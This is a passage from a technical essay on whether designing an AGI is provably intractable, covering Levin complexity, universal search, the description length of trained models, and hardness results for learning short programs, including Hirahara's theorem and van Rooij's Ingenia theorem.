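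The second and third strings have about the same Kt, but they are hard to produce in different senses. Nobody can work out a particular sequence of coin tosses without being told it, but anyone who needs any random string can toss a coin. A commenter on *Computation complexity of AGI design* pointed out that random strings have the highest possible K and are trivial to produce. Kosoy answered that she meant Levin complexity, but random strings also have the highest possible Kt. The commenter also mentioned programs that solve SAT, which have a tiny K even though they may take exponential time to run. Their Kt is also tiny, because it measures the difficulty of producing the program's code, not the time the code takes to run.

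A designer doesn't need one particular string either. Any sufficiently intelligent program will do, so the relevant number is the lowest Kt among acceptable programs. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem or predicting the Higgs boson?*, measures the hardness of a search this way. He points out that the measure lets us ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's theorem in particular, not just proofs in general. AGI design could be hard in the same sense without belonging to an infinite family of problems.

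### Levin's universal search

Levin complexity is closely connected to a method for solving any problem whose solutions a computer can check. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes a version that works in phases:

1. Begin with phase i = 1.
2. Run every program p of fewer than i bits for 2^(i − l(p)) steps, including the time it takes to check its output.
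3. Stop if an output passes the check.
4. Otherwise, increase i by one and go back to step 2.

In phase 21, for example, a 10-bit program gets 2,048 steps, a 15-bit program gets 64 and a 20-bit program gets two. Shorter programs get more steps because there are fewer of them.

If the programs are written so that none is the beginning of another, the fractions 2^(−l(p)) add up to at most 1, by a theorem called the Kraft inequality. Phase i therefore takes at most 2ⁱ steps, and all the phases up to and including phase i take fewer than 2ⁱ⁺¹ in total.

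A program of length l that needs t steps to output a solution and have it checked gets enough time once 2^(i − l) is at least t, which means that i is at least l + log₂ t. The solution's Kt is the smallest value of l + log₂ t for any program that outputs it, with checking time included in t. So the search succeeds in about phase Kt, after a total of 2^Kt steps, give or take a small constant factor.

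Levin showed that no method solves such search problems faster than universal search by more than a constant factor. This factor doesn't grow with the size of the problem, but it can still be huge. If an unknown 1,000-bit program could design an AGI in a day, universal search might take 2¹⁰⁰⁰ days, or about 10³⁰¹. Levin warns that every redundant bit the programming language requires doubles the time. He still doubts that the factor has to be enormous, because brains that evolved for jumping in trees have proved Fermat's theorem. He suspects that brains have an efficient, fairly universal method of guessing built in, but he calls this "just a feeling".

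The method also needs a quick way to check solutions. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) notes that this is a problem when the candidates are an agent's policies, because their results may vary between trials. Kosoy had no quick test for general intelligence, so even 2^Kt steps may not be enough to find an AGI by this method.

### When a high Kt makes design hard

Universal search gives an upper limit on the time it takes to find a program. The definition of Kt also gives a lower limit. If a program of length L outputs x in t steps, then L + log₂ t can't be less than Kt(x), and so

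t ≥ 2^(Kt(x) − L).

Let k be the lowest Kt of any program that counts as an AGI, and let L be the total length in bits of everything that goes into the design process, including its instructions and data. The process must take at least 2^(k − L) steps. Suppose k is 1,000. Designers who start with 900 bits need at least 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. With 950 bits they need at least 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 13 days. With 1,000 bits the minimum is a single step, so the bound is no longer a meaningful limit.

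Kosoy guessed that more intelligent programs have a higher Kt. If she is right, each step up in intelligence requires the designer either to supply more information or to search for exponentially longer. But a high k makes AGI design intractable only if the designers have far fewer than k bits of useful information. Kosoy seems to have agreed, since she wrote that the brain's heuristics are "so heuristic that there is no practical way to invent them" without copying them from the brain. She didn't estimate k or how much useful information designers have.

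The closest thing to a proof of her guess is a theorem about programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, defines a predictor as able to learn a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. For any predictor, one can write a slightly longer program that runs the predictor and always outputs the opposite of its guess, so the predictor is wrong about every bit. So a predictor that can learn every sequence with a K of up to n must itself have a K of at least about n. Since Kt is never lower than K, its Kt must be at least about n too. Legg notes that similar results hold for measures of complexity that take time into account.

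This supports Kosoy's guess about one very demanding ability, but it doesn't show that human-level intelligence requires a high Kt. People can't learn every sequence up to some high level of complexity. On the Legg-Hutter measure, failing in a 10,000-bit environment barely lowers an agent's score, because that environment's weight is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A simple predictor can also learn some very complex sequences. For example, if a sequence consists of a million random bits followed by endless zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will be right about every bit after the first million.

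### Whether the logarithm hides the difficulty

After Kosoy explained that she meant Kt, the commenter who had raised the example of random strings made two more objections. The first was that the logarithm makes running time negligible. A search that lasts 2¹⁰⁰ years adds only about 160 bits, whereas just writing down the problem can take several kilobytes. The commenter suggested adding the running time itself, rather than its logarithm, to the program's length.

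The arithmetic is right, and even 10³⁰ operations add only about 100 bits to Kt. So if people can produce a program at all, nearly all of its Kt beyond the first hundred bits or so is information that somebody has to supply. A Kt in the millions therefore suggests that the designers need a lot of information rather than a lot of computing time.

The logarithm is justified, though, because each missing bit of information doubles the number of possibilities to guess from. Without the logarithm, a 1,000-bit program that runs for 10²⁷ steps would score about 10²⁷, and its length would hardly affect the total. That score would measure the work of running a known procedure but not the difficulty of finding it. It is more informative to keep length and running time separate and ask how long the design takes with a given amount of information.

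The commenter's second objection was that a program could hide the search inside the AGI. Suppose a short program would find an AGI after an astronomically long search. We could change it to output the search code instead of running it, so that the search happens when the "AGI" starts up. Outputting this code takes almost no time, so the code's Kt is about the same as its K.

Kosoy replied that a program with a very long start-up would get a low score on her resource-bounded measure and wouldn't count as an AGI. This answers the objection as long as the measure limits the start-up time, which the original Legg-Hutter measure doesn't. But if the start-up took only six months, there would be no reason to exclude the program. Its owners could wait six months and then copy the result, so they would have solved the design problem.

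### Arguments from Kolmogorov complexity alone

Some people argue that an AGI must have a very low K because a short program can produce one. The short program runs every program of up to n bits on an intelligence test for a fixed number of steps and prints the one with the best score. The test has to be computable, so it would have to approximate the Legg-Hutter measure.

Suppose the instructions and the test take up 10,000 bits, and the shortest AGI that runs fast enough is a million bits long. The K of the AGI that this search finds is then only about 10,000. But the search tries about 2^1,000,000 candidates, so its running time adds at least a million bits to the total:

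- Searching gives a Kt of at most about 1,010,000, plus the logarithm of the time each test takes.
- Printing the AGI's code bit by bit gives a Kt of at most about 1,000,020.

So the short program doesn't lower Kt, because it saves 990,000 bits of length but doubles the running time a million times. Kt could still be far below a million, since there may be another program that is both short and fast. AlphaZero's training program was simple to describe and finished in a practical amount of time, so the resulting network has a fairly low Kt as well as a low K. But a low K alone is no evidence that an AGI is easy to find.

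Max Schlereth, posting as ICBTheory, draws the opposite conclusion from Kolmogorov complexity in *AGI Is Mathematically Impossible (3)* (2025). He claims that many real-world problems, particularly those that involve social meaning, are incompressible, so no finite algorithm can learn them. Most strings are incompressible, but this doesn't show that the problems people care about are, and there is no general way to check because K is uncomputable. Something incompressible can also still be learned. A program can store an incompressible list of random telephone numbers, and one reader of Schlereth's post suggested that an AGI could memorise human solutions to any incompressible problems. Several others pointed out that human brains already have general intelligence. Schlereth could reply that brains don't follow algorithms, but then his conclusion would depend on that claim and not on Kolmogorov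 complexity. If he means that no algorithm can solve every problem perfectly, he may be right, but people can't do that either, and AGI as defined here doesn't have to.

### The complexity of a trained model

Developers of large language models write code that adjusts the numerical weights of a neural network until the network predicts its training data well, rather than writing the finished program themselves. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) points out that an untrained network contains very little information, however large it is, because its architecture and a random seed are enough to specify it. During training, information passes from the data into the weights.

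Anyone with the code and the data can repeat the training, which gives an upper limit on the trained model's Levin complexity:

Kt(model) ≤ length of the training code + length of the data + log₂(number of operations), plus a small constant.

Here is a rough calculation for a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The sizes of the code and the data are assumptions. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

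| Term | Assumed size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | 1 megabyte | 8 million |
| Data | 10 trillion tokens, compressed to one bit each | 10 trillion |
| Computation | 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 89 |

Almost all of the total comes from the data rather than the computation. Storing the weights directly would give a similar figure, since a trillion weights of 16 bits each would come to 16 trillion bits.

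These are only upper limits, and much of the data may leave no trace in the model. Prequential coding, described in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), helps estimate how much of it does. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained models. The sender uses the model's predictions to compress the first batch of data, and then both train on that batch. Their models stay identical, and later batches take fewer bits to send as the predictions improve. The receiver ends up with both the data and the trained model without being sent the weights.

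The length of the whole message is the area under the loss curve, which plots the model's prediction error during training. Sending the data using the finished model from the start would take only part of that length. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that the remainder is an upper limit on a description length for the trained weights, relative to the range of weights that the training method tends to produce. If the remainder averaged a tenth of a bit per token, it would total a trillion bits for 10 trillion tokens. The model could then still contain far more information than the 89 bits that its computation contributes.

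### Data as free input

Universal search might take about 2 to the power of 10 trillion steps to find a string with a Kt of 10 trillion. Yet developers can train a model whose known upper bound on Kt is that high with 5 × 10²⁶ operations. They can copy their training text from what other people have already written. Copying a trillion bits takes time proportional to a trillion, while guessing them could take time proportional to 2 to the power of a trillion.

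Conditional Levin complexity allows for this. It measures the cost of producing x for someone who already has y:

Kt(x | y) = min { l(p) + log₂ time(p, y) : U(p, y) = x }.

*Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the conditional Kolmogorov complexity of a trained model, given the data, is zero if we also know its initial weights and how it was trained. Its conditional Levin complexity (Kt) is then at most about 89 bits, plus a few for the instruction to start training, because the training took roughly 2⁸⁹, or 6 × 10²⁶, operations. Conditional Kt therefore gives a sensible estimate of the work involved, while unconditional Kt vastly overestimates it.

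The training code should count as free input as well, once it exists. Finding a megabyte of code by blind search could take 2^8,000,000 steps, but programmers write that much by drawing on mathematics, earlier software and the results of experiments. So for Kt(AGI | y) to measure how hard it is to design an AGI, y has to include everything that designers know or can observe. Kosoy's conjecture then becomes the claim that this value is still too high for every program that counts as an AGI. Present-day computers could handle a value of 90 bits, but 200 bits would mean at least about 10⁶⁰ steps for any process with only short further instructions. Nobody knows the actual value, and Kt is hard to compute even for strings we can write down.

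Conditional Kt can be high even when the designer has a lot of data. A stream cipher with a fixed 256-bit key is again an example. A long enough stretch of its output normally determines the key, so the key's conditional K is low, because a short program can find the key by trying every possibility. But this search takes up to 2²⁵⁶ steps, and if no method is much faster, the key's conditional Kt is about as high as it would be with no data.

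So Kosoy's conjecture could be true even though designers have trillions of bits of relevant data. Levin describes learning from data as a search for a short program that reproduces it. He notes that such a program runs about as fast as the process that generated the data, but finding the program may be hard.

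## What has been proved about the difficulty of finding programs?

Nobody has proved that the AGI design problem is hard. But complexity theorists have studied simpler problems in which the task is also to find a short program that meets a specification. The specification may be a complete list of outputs, or a sample of examples from which the program has to predict the rest. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey this field and its links with machine learning. These are the problems closest to AGI design:

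| Problem | Given | Question | Proved NP-hard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum circuit size | The full table of a function's outputs and a number s | Does a circuit of at most s gates compute the function? | No |
| Levin complexity | A string x and a number k | Is Kt(x) at most k? | No |
| Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity | A string x, a time limit t and a length s | Does a program of at most s bits print x within t steps? | No |
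| Learning a short program | Examples with labels, a time limit t and a length s | Does a program of at most s bits give every example its label within t steps? | Yes, in 2022 |

Finding the shortest program is at least as hard as answering these yes-or-no questions, because knowing its length is enough to answer them. An algorithm that answers the questions doesn't automatically find the program.

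### Small circuits

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. For example, two gates are enough to compute the function that outputs 1 if an odd number of its three input bits are 1, whose table of outputs is 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1. Most functions of 20 bits need tens of thousands of gates, because there are far more functions than small circuits. The minimum circuit size problem is to decide from a function's table whether a small circuit can compute it.

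The problem is in NP, since anyone can test a given circuit on every row of the table. Whether it is NP-hard has been open for about half a century. In *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, Hirahara (2022) repeats a report that Levin delayed publishing his work on NP-completeness because he hoped to include this problem.

The main obstacle is that a reduction from satisfiability (SAT) would have to turn every unsatisfiable formula into the table of a function that has no small circuit. Most functions have no small circuit, but theorists can hardly ever prove this of a particular one. Kabanets and Cai showed in 2000 that an ordinary deterministic reduction would prove that some problems solvable in exponential time have no circuits of polynomial size, which would settle a major open question. *Learning sums of powers of low-degree polynomials in the non-degenerate case* (2020)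 mentions a similar consequence, a proof that randomised algorithms cannot solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time without error.

There is better evidence for the weaker claim that the problem has no polynomial-time algorithm. This is true if one-way functions exist, as most cryptography assumes. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. For example, multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering the primes from the product seems to be hard.

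### Computing Levin complexity

*Power from Random Strings* (Allender, Buhrman and colleagues, 2006) came close to showing that computing Levin complexity (Kt) takes exponential time. It proved that a machine that can guess, check its guesses and look up the Kt of any string could solve every exponential-time problem in polynomial time. Some of those problems provably take exponential time on an ordinary computer, so the result would prove that Kt is hard to compute if the machine could manage without guessing. Since it may need to guess, an easily computed Kt would imply only that every exponential-time problem is in NP. Hardly any theorist believes that, but nobody has refuted it.

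The results proved without assumptions are much weaker. Brandt (2024), in *Lower Bounds for Levin–Kolmogorov Complexity*, showed that no deterministic algorithm can decide in linear time whether Kt(x) is at most k. The lower bound rises to quadratic time on a computer that can access any memory location in one step. Schoolbook addition takes linear time and schoolbook multiplication takes quadratic time, so both bounds are far below exponential time.

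Researchers have proved stronger results about variants of Kt. One variant allows the program to toss coins, provided it prints the string with probability at least two thirds. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) presents Oliveira's proof that no randomised polynomial-time algorithm can even estimate this variant. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that circuits of somewhat more than polynomial size cannot estimate another variant, in which the program may guess. Neither result relies on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, which is rare in this field.

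These theorems have limited relevance to AGI design because they are about measuring the Kt of an existing string. Designers who are still looking for an AGI's code have no string to measure, and they would not need to know its Kt once they had the code.

### Shortest programs and one-way functions

Time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity sets a time limit instead of adding a penalty for running time. K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. Whether computing it is NP-hard is another longstanding open problem, according to *Hardness of Computing Nondeterministic Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hu, Lu and Oliveira, 2026). But theorists know exactly what would follow if the problem were hard on average.

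Liu and Pass proved in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity* (2020) that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is slightly hard to compute for random strings. "Slightly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomised algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings once n is large enough. The theorem holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, where ε is any positive constant.

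One half of the proof starts from a function that takes a number l and a long string of bits. It runs the first l bits as a program for t steps, then outputs l and whatever the program printed. This function is easy to compute. Reversing it for a given l and x means finding an l-bit program that prints x. Someone who could nearly always do this could take a random string x and try l = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the reversal succeeds. The first l that works is K^t(x). So if K^t is hard to compute, the function is hard to reverse, which makes it a weak one-way function. Theorists know how to turn weak one-way functions into strong ones.

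The other half uses the fact that any one-way function can be turned into a generator that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that looks random. Like the output of a stream cipher, this longer string has a short program, so an algorithm that computed K^t would distinguish it from a random string. Liu and Pass had to design a special generator because an algorithm that is right about most random strings might be wrong about the few that an ordinary generator produces.

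The theorem covers finding a shortest program as well as computing its length. It is therefore a result about program search on typical inputs, and it rests on an assumption that most cryptographers accept. But very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, so an algorithm that always answers "1,000" for 1,000-bit strings is nearly always close to the correct length. The hard part is eliminating the remaining error of a few bits, which a designer has no reason to care about.

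An older theorem, proved by Impagliazzo and Levin in 1990, is more relevant to intelligence. It concerns a program that is given the beginning of the output of an efficient random process and has to continue it with the right probabilities. This is infeasible for some processes if and only if one-way functions exist. The task resembles Solomonoff induction with a time limit, so the theorem supplies part of what was missing from Kosoy's argument about induction. It shows that prediction this general is hard if some codes are unbreakable. But like her argument, it concerns the difficulty of running a predictor, not of designing one.

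### Hirahara's problem

In 1991 Ker-I Ko asked how hard it is to find a short program that fits a set of labelled examples. Each example is a string of bits labelled 0 or 1, and the program has to output the right label for each string. Ko proved that no one could show this problem to be NP-hard using the usual methods of complexity theory, which would work equally well if every computer had access to the same oracle. Hirahara found a method that does not have this limitation.

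He started with a problem about logical formulas that contain "and" and "or" but no "not", such as

(A or B) and (B or C).

Making every variable true satisfies any formula of this kind, so the question is how few true variables are enough. Here B is enough by itself. For long formulas, even a rough estimate of the smallest number is NP-hard to find. Hirahara's reduction turns such a formula into a set of labelled examples:

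1. Give each variable a long random key, which stays the same for all the examples.
2. Pick a secret bit at random. Split it into shares, one for each variable, so that a group of shares reveals the secret exactly when making those variables true satisfies the formula.
3. Encrypt each share with the key of its variable.
4. Write down the encrypted shares as the string and the secret as its label. Go back to step 2 for the next example.

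To split the secret according to the formula above, we pick another random bit, r. A gets r, and C gets a bit that is 1 if r and the secret differ and 0 if they are the same. B gets copies of both, so B's share is enough to reveal the secret. A's and C's shares together also reveal it, but either one alone gives no information about it.

A program can predict the labels if it contains B's key or the keys of both A and C. If each key has 1,000 bits, the program will be a little over 1,000 bits long with B's key and a little over 2,000 with the other two. The keys are random, so they can't be compressed, and a program too short to hold enough keys can't recover the secret. The length of the shortest successful program, in bits, is therefore about 1,000 times the smallest number of true variables. Anyone who could quickly find that length could also quickly solve the problem about formulas.

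Hirahara's theorem is stronger than this sketch suggests. The input is a length s and a circuit that generates examples, each of which is an n-bit string with a label. It is NP-hard, using randomised reductions, to tell these two cases apart:

- Some program of s bits runs in polynomial time and always gives the right label.
- Every program of up to s × n^ε bits, however slow, is right with a probability of at most 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)).

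Here δ is any positive constant, and ε shrinks very slowly as n grows. In the second case, even programs considerably longer than s bits do almost no better than tossing a coin. Hirahara also used his method to show that the minimum circuit size problem is NP-hard when the table has blanks, which are rows where any output is allowed.

A designer would normally accept a program that is right most of the time. Hirahara and Nanashima (2026), in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, proved that the problem remains NP-hard even if the short program only has to fit most of the examples. They also worked out how much extra length makes a difference, in terms of a number ℓ, which is roughly how many bits of help a random process needs to generate each example. The problem is NP-hard if the program may be up to slightly less than ℓ times as long as the shortest one. If it may be up to some constant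 times ℓ times as long, the problem is unlikely to be NP-hard, but it is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist.

### A short program or any program

Hirahara points out that it is easy to find some rule that fits his examples. The encryption is simple enough that a string's label is 1 if a fixed set of positions in the string contains an odd number of 1s. The learner only has to find out which positions are in the set.

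Suppose the strings have three bits and the examples are these:

- 001 has the label 0, so the third position doesn't count.
- 011 has the label 1. The third position doesn't count, so the second must.
- 110 has the label 1. The second position already accounts for that, so the first doesn't count.

The label therefore always equals the second bit. This method is called Gaussian elimination, and it is the standard way to solve simultaneous equations. For strings of 1,000 bits, it needs only slightly more than 1,000 examples and takes about 1,000³ steps, or one second on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

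The rule it finds predicts new labels perfectly, but a program that uses it has to store a yes or no for every position in the string, so the program may be many times longer than the shortest one. With the same examples, then, it is easy to find a program that predicts well but NP-hard to tell whether a short one exists.

Theorists call learning proper if the learner's answer must have the same restricted form as the rule that produced the labels, and improper if any efficient program will do. Pitt and Valiant found in 1988 that proper learning can be much harder than improper learning. For example, it is NP-hard to find a rule that fits the examples and consists of at most three alternatives, such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or (B and E)". But every such rule can also be written as a list of conditions that must all hold, each with at most three parts, such as "A or C or B". A learner can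 quickly find a list that fits by starting with all possible conditions and crossing out those that the examples violate.

An AGI's designer is like an improper learner. The program has to fit in the memory of an available computer and run fast enough, but it doesn't have to be close to the shortest possible. Kosoy's conjecture measures the problem by the length of the program, so it matters whether the designer may use a longer one. If longer programs are acceptable, theorems about the shortest program don't show that design is hard.

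### Learning with any program

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard model of learning from examples, known as "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, in 1984. An unknown rule assigns a label to every string of n bits, and strings arrive at random from some unknown distribution. The learner sees labelled examples and must output a program that predicts the labels of new strings from the same distribution. It succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program mislabels at most a fraction ε of new strings. Theorists call a class of rules learnable if one algorithm does this for every rule in the class, in time that grows only polynomially with n, 1/ε and 1/δ.

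Identifying a good program takes surprisingly little data. Suppose some 1,000-bit program gives the right labels, and the learner outputs any program of up to 1,000 bits that fits m examples. A bad program, meaning one that is wrong about more than 1 per cent of strings, fits all m with a probability of at most 0.99^m. There are about 2¹⁰⁰¹ programs of up to 1,000 bits, so 70,000 examples are enough to make it 99 per cent certain that no bad program fits. The difficulty lies entirely in the computation, since trying every program would take about 2¹⁰⁰¹ tests.

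Cryptography provides cases in which this computation appears to be infeasible. In the RSA system, anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but decrypting it takes a private key. An attacker can therefore make as many training examples as they like by encrypting random messages and labeling each encrypted message with the last bit of the original. As with a stream cipher, a small program with the private key built in predicts every label. However, an attacker could use any learner that did even slightly better than guessing to break RSA.

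Kearns and Valiant (1989), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, proved that even some very simple kinds of rules are hard to learn if breaking RSA, or one of a few similar problems, is hard. Under that assumption, no efficient algorithm can learn all logical formulas of polynomial size, all finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states), or all neural networks with a small fixed number of layers. This holds even when the learner may output any efficient program, so allowing longer programs doesn't help.

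Drawing the strings from a simple distribution doesn't help much either. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, proved that even shallow neural networks are hard to learn when their inputs follow a bell curve. They assume that there are secure pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed.

These results come closer to Kosoy's conjecture than those about shortest programs, because they describe fast and fairly short programs that nobody can find in any form from examples. But they only show that no algorithm learns every rule in a class. The rules that are hard to learn contain secret keys, and many others in the same class may be easy.

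They also rely on stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP. Nobody has proved, without extra assumptions, that improper learning is NP-hard, and Hirahara describes one reason a proof may be difficult. Applebaum, Barak and Xiao showed in 2008 that the most common kinds of reduction can't prove it unless a widely held belief about complexity classes is false.

Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026), in *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, proved under two assumptions that a learning problem is NP-hard. The problem is to tell, given a circuit that generates labelled examples, whether some circuit of size s always gives the right label or no circuit, even one of size nearly exponential in s, does noticeably better than guessing. The first assumption is that programs can be scrambled so well that nobody can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally large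 programs that do the same thing. The second is that no single system for proving logical truths is nearly as good as every other system.

### Training a network with three nodes

Blum and Rivest (1992) proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that it is NP-complete to determine whether any choice of weights and thresholds makes a three-node neural network fit a given set of examples. Two of the nodes each receive the same n inputs, calculate a weighted sum and output 1 if it exceeds a threshold. The third node combines their outputs in the same way.

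Here, too, the difficulty depends on restricting the answer, in this case to a network with exactly this structure. Blum and Rivest showed that a more powerful network can be easier to train. Suppose each example is labeled according to whether two unknown weighted sums of its inputs have the same sign. Finding the two sums directly looks hard, but they have the same sign exactly when their product is positive. Multiplying out this product gives a single weighted sum of the n² products of pairs of inputs, so a network with one node that receives these n² products can represent the rule. This network has more weights, but a standard method called linear programming quickly finds values for them that fit the examples.

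### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible functions, no learning method is better than any other at predicting what it hasn't seen. They are sometimes used to argue that general learning is impossible. For example, a function might assign 0 or 1 to each of the eight strings of three bits, and a learner might see the labels of six strings and have to guess the other two. Four functions fit what it has seen, because the remaining strings could be labelled 00, 01, 10 or 11. Whatever the learner guesses, it gets an average of one of the two labels right across those four functions.

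This reasoning applies equally to a learner with unlimited computing time, so it can't show that learning is computationally intractable. It does show that every successful learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others that fit the same data. Guerzhoy gives the example of convolutional networks, which learn well from photographs because their structure suits natural images. He argues that any proof that learning an AGI is intractable has to allow for the possibility that some learner has a bias that suits the task. Researchers may never find such a bias, but they haven't proved that it can't be found.

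The Legg-Hutter measure is also biased toward simplicity. It gives simple environments more weight, so its scores don't average out in the way that the no-free-lunch theorems require.

### What gradient descent can learn

Some theorems are more encouraging. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in whatever direction reduces the error. In *On the Universality of Deep Learning*, Abbe and Sandon (2020) proved that if some polynomial-time algorithm can learn a class of functions from examples, then a neural network of polynomial size can learn it too, using gradient descent on a few examples at a time.

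The theorem covers the odd-or-even rules that Gaussian elimination can learn but many simpler statistical methods can't. It still holds if there are small random errors in calculating the changes, but not if each change is also an average over a very large batch of examples, because the averages then contain too little information about these rules.

Networks in practice start from random weights, but Abbe and Sandon's network starts from weights chosen to make it imitate the other learning algorithm, and it uses changes in those weights as memory. A developer would in effect have to program the network to learn. The result shows that gradient descent can in principle learn anything that is efficiently learnable, but it doesn't show that general intelligence is efficiently learnable.

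Hirahara and Nanashima note that if one-way functions did not exist, there would be efficient algorithms for typical cases of many learning tasks, including learning rules from labelled examples and learning to imitate an unknown random process. So if these tasks are hard in typical cases, one-way functions must exist.

### The theorem closest to AGI design

Hirahara's theorem shows that one version of the AGI design problem is NP-hard. In this version, the input includes the intelligence measure, given as a circuit that generates examples. An agent sees a single string, guesses its label and gets a reward if it is right. Deciding whether a program of at most s bits can score well is the same problem that Hirahara studied.

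This agent has no chance to learn, though. If it could keep guessing, it could infer the labels from its rewards. A short program that remembered them and used Gaussian elimination would soon guess correctly almost every time in every environment of this kind, so the designer could submit that program for every instance without any search. A measure that gives agents time to learn would therefore make Hirahara's instances easy.

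The theorem by Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets still applies when agents can learn. At any point, an agent's program and memory together amount to a circuit that predicts the next label. If no circuit of reasonable size predicts noticeably better than guessing, no agent of reasonable size can learn to do so. If a small enough circuit exists, a designer who found it could build it into the agent from the start. So, on their two assumptions, the design problem is NP-hard even for agents that learn, as long as the measure is part of the input. Their theorem comes closest of all these results to showing that AGI design is intractable.

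It still falls well short of Kosoy's conjecture, partly because NP-hardness doesn't imply that the time grows exponentially with program length. A reduction can produce a program much longer than the original problem. In Hirahara's outline of his proof, a formula with n variables needs keys of more than n² bits, so a program that holds most of the keys has more than about n³ bits. A million-bit program therefore corresponds to a formula with at most about 100 variables. Even if solving the formula took 2ⁿ steps, the implied lower bound for finding the program would be at most about 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2^1,000,000 for brute force.

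The other difference is that an AGI's designer doesn't have to succeed with every possible measure. The theorems show that design is hard for some environments, which the proofs construct by encrypting or scrambling the answer. An agent that failed in all of them might still score highly on the Legg-Hutter measure, or do everything people can. To show that creating AGI is hard, one would need to find the same difficulty in tasks that a general intelligence has to master. Van Rooij and colleagues claim to have found it in human behaviour.

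## Has learning human-like behaviour from data been proved intractable?

Van Rooij and colleagues present the Ingenia theorem as a proof that no feasible method can learn to behave like a human from examples of human behaviour. Their proof shows that a certain learning problem is intractable, on assumptions that nearly all complexity theorists accept. But that problem requires a method that can learn from any source of data, and the proof gives no reason to think that human behaviour is one of the sources that are hard to learn from.

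### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries to build an AGI by machine learning. They use "AGI" to mean a system with human-like or human-level cognition, which can apply any belief to any new problem. They give the example of a person who plays a game of chess, works out why the opponent has left the room angry, and later uses the incident in a novel. Ingenia studies what people do and looks for a program that behaves like this.

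Real developers face many obstacles that have nothing to do with complexity theory. They train their systems largely on material from the internet, often stripped of its context, and they rarely know exactly which situation prompted which behaviour. To isolate the difficulty of the learning itself, the authors remove these obstacles:

- Ingenia can sample examples at random from the true distribution of human behaviour.
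- The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail.
- Ingenia can use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program exists, because the authors grant that human cognition is a form of computation.
- The program only has to be slightly more human-like than chance, and the method only has to find it occasionally.

The theorem holds even if every candidate program runs in polynomial time, so the difficulty is in finding the program, not running it. The paper argues that if Ingenia's task is intractable under these conditions, the real task must be at least as hard.

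The task is to imitate people, which differs from performing as well as they do. A chess program that beats every human doesn't choose the moves humans would, and it can learn by playing against itself. An AGI, meaning a program that matches human performance across a very wide range of tasks, might likewise do many of those tasks in its own way. So even a correct proof that imitation is intractable would not rule out other ways of creating an AGI.

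### The formal problem

Van Rooij and colleagues call Ingenia's problem AI-by-Learning. The engineer receives an integer K and a way of sampling from a distribution D. The task is to find a program L_A of at most K bits, describing an algorithm A, such that with probability at least δ(n)

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is a situation, written as a string of n bits. The number n measures how complex the situations are.
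- B is the set of all possible behaviours, each written as a string of m bits.
- B_s is the set of behaviours that a human might display in situation s. The formula treats its size as the same for every situation.
- D is the distribution that produces the examples, which are pairs of a situation and a behaviour. The probability on the left is over situations drawn from D.
- A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s.
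- K is the maximum length of the program. The authors describe it as the computer memory available for storing the program.
- |B_s|/|B| is the chance level, which is how often a behaviour picked at random would be human-like.
- ε(n) is how far above chance the algorithm has to be.
- δ(n) is how often the learning method has to produce such an algorithm. It may fail the rest of the time.

Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be any "non-negligible" functions, meaning that for some fixed number d they are at least 1/n^d once n is large enough. For example, a margin of 1/n² is non-negligible, but 1/2ⁿ is not. The difference affects whether anyone could detect the margin, because it takes roughly 1/ε² tests to tell whether an algorithm beats chance by ε. When n is 100, detecting a margin of 1/n² takes about a hundred million tests, and detecting 1/2ⁿ takes about 10⁶⁰.

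Ingenia has to achieve very little. If people in each situation press one of two buttons, and only one is the human-like choice, then |B| is 2, |B_s| is 1 and the chance level is one half. If n is 100 and ε(n) is 1/n², the algorithm has to choose correctly with a probability of 0.5001. In 10,000 situations it would make about 5,001 human-like choices, against 5,000 for a coin toss. If δ(n) is 1/n, the learning method may also produce a useless algorithm 99 times out of 100.

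An impossibility result is stronger if it rules out meeting even a low standard, provided that it is about the right problem. If nobody can build an algorithm that makes even 5,001 human-like choices out of 10,000, nobody can build one that makes 9,900.

### How the proof works

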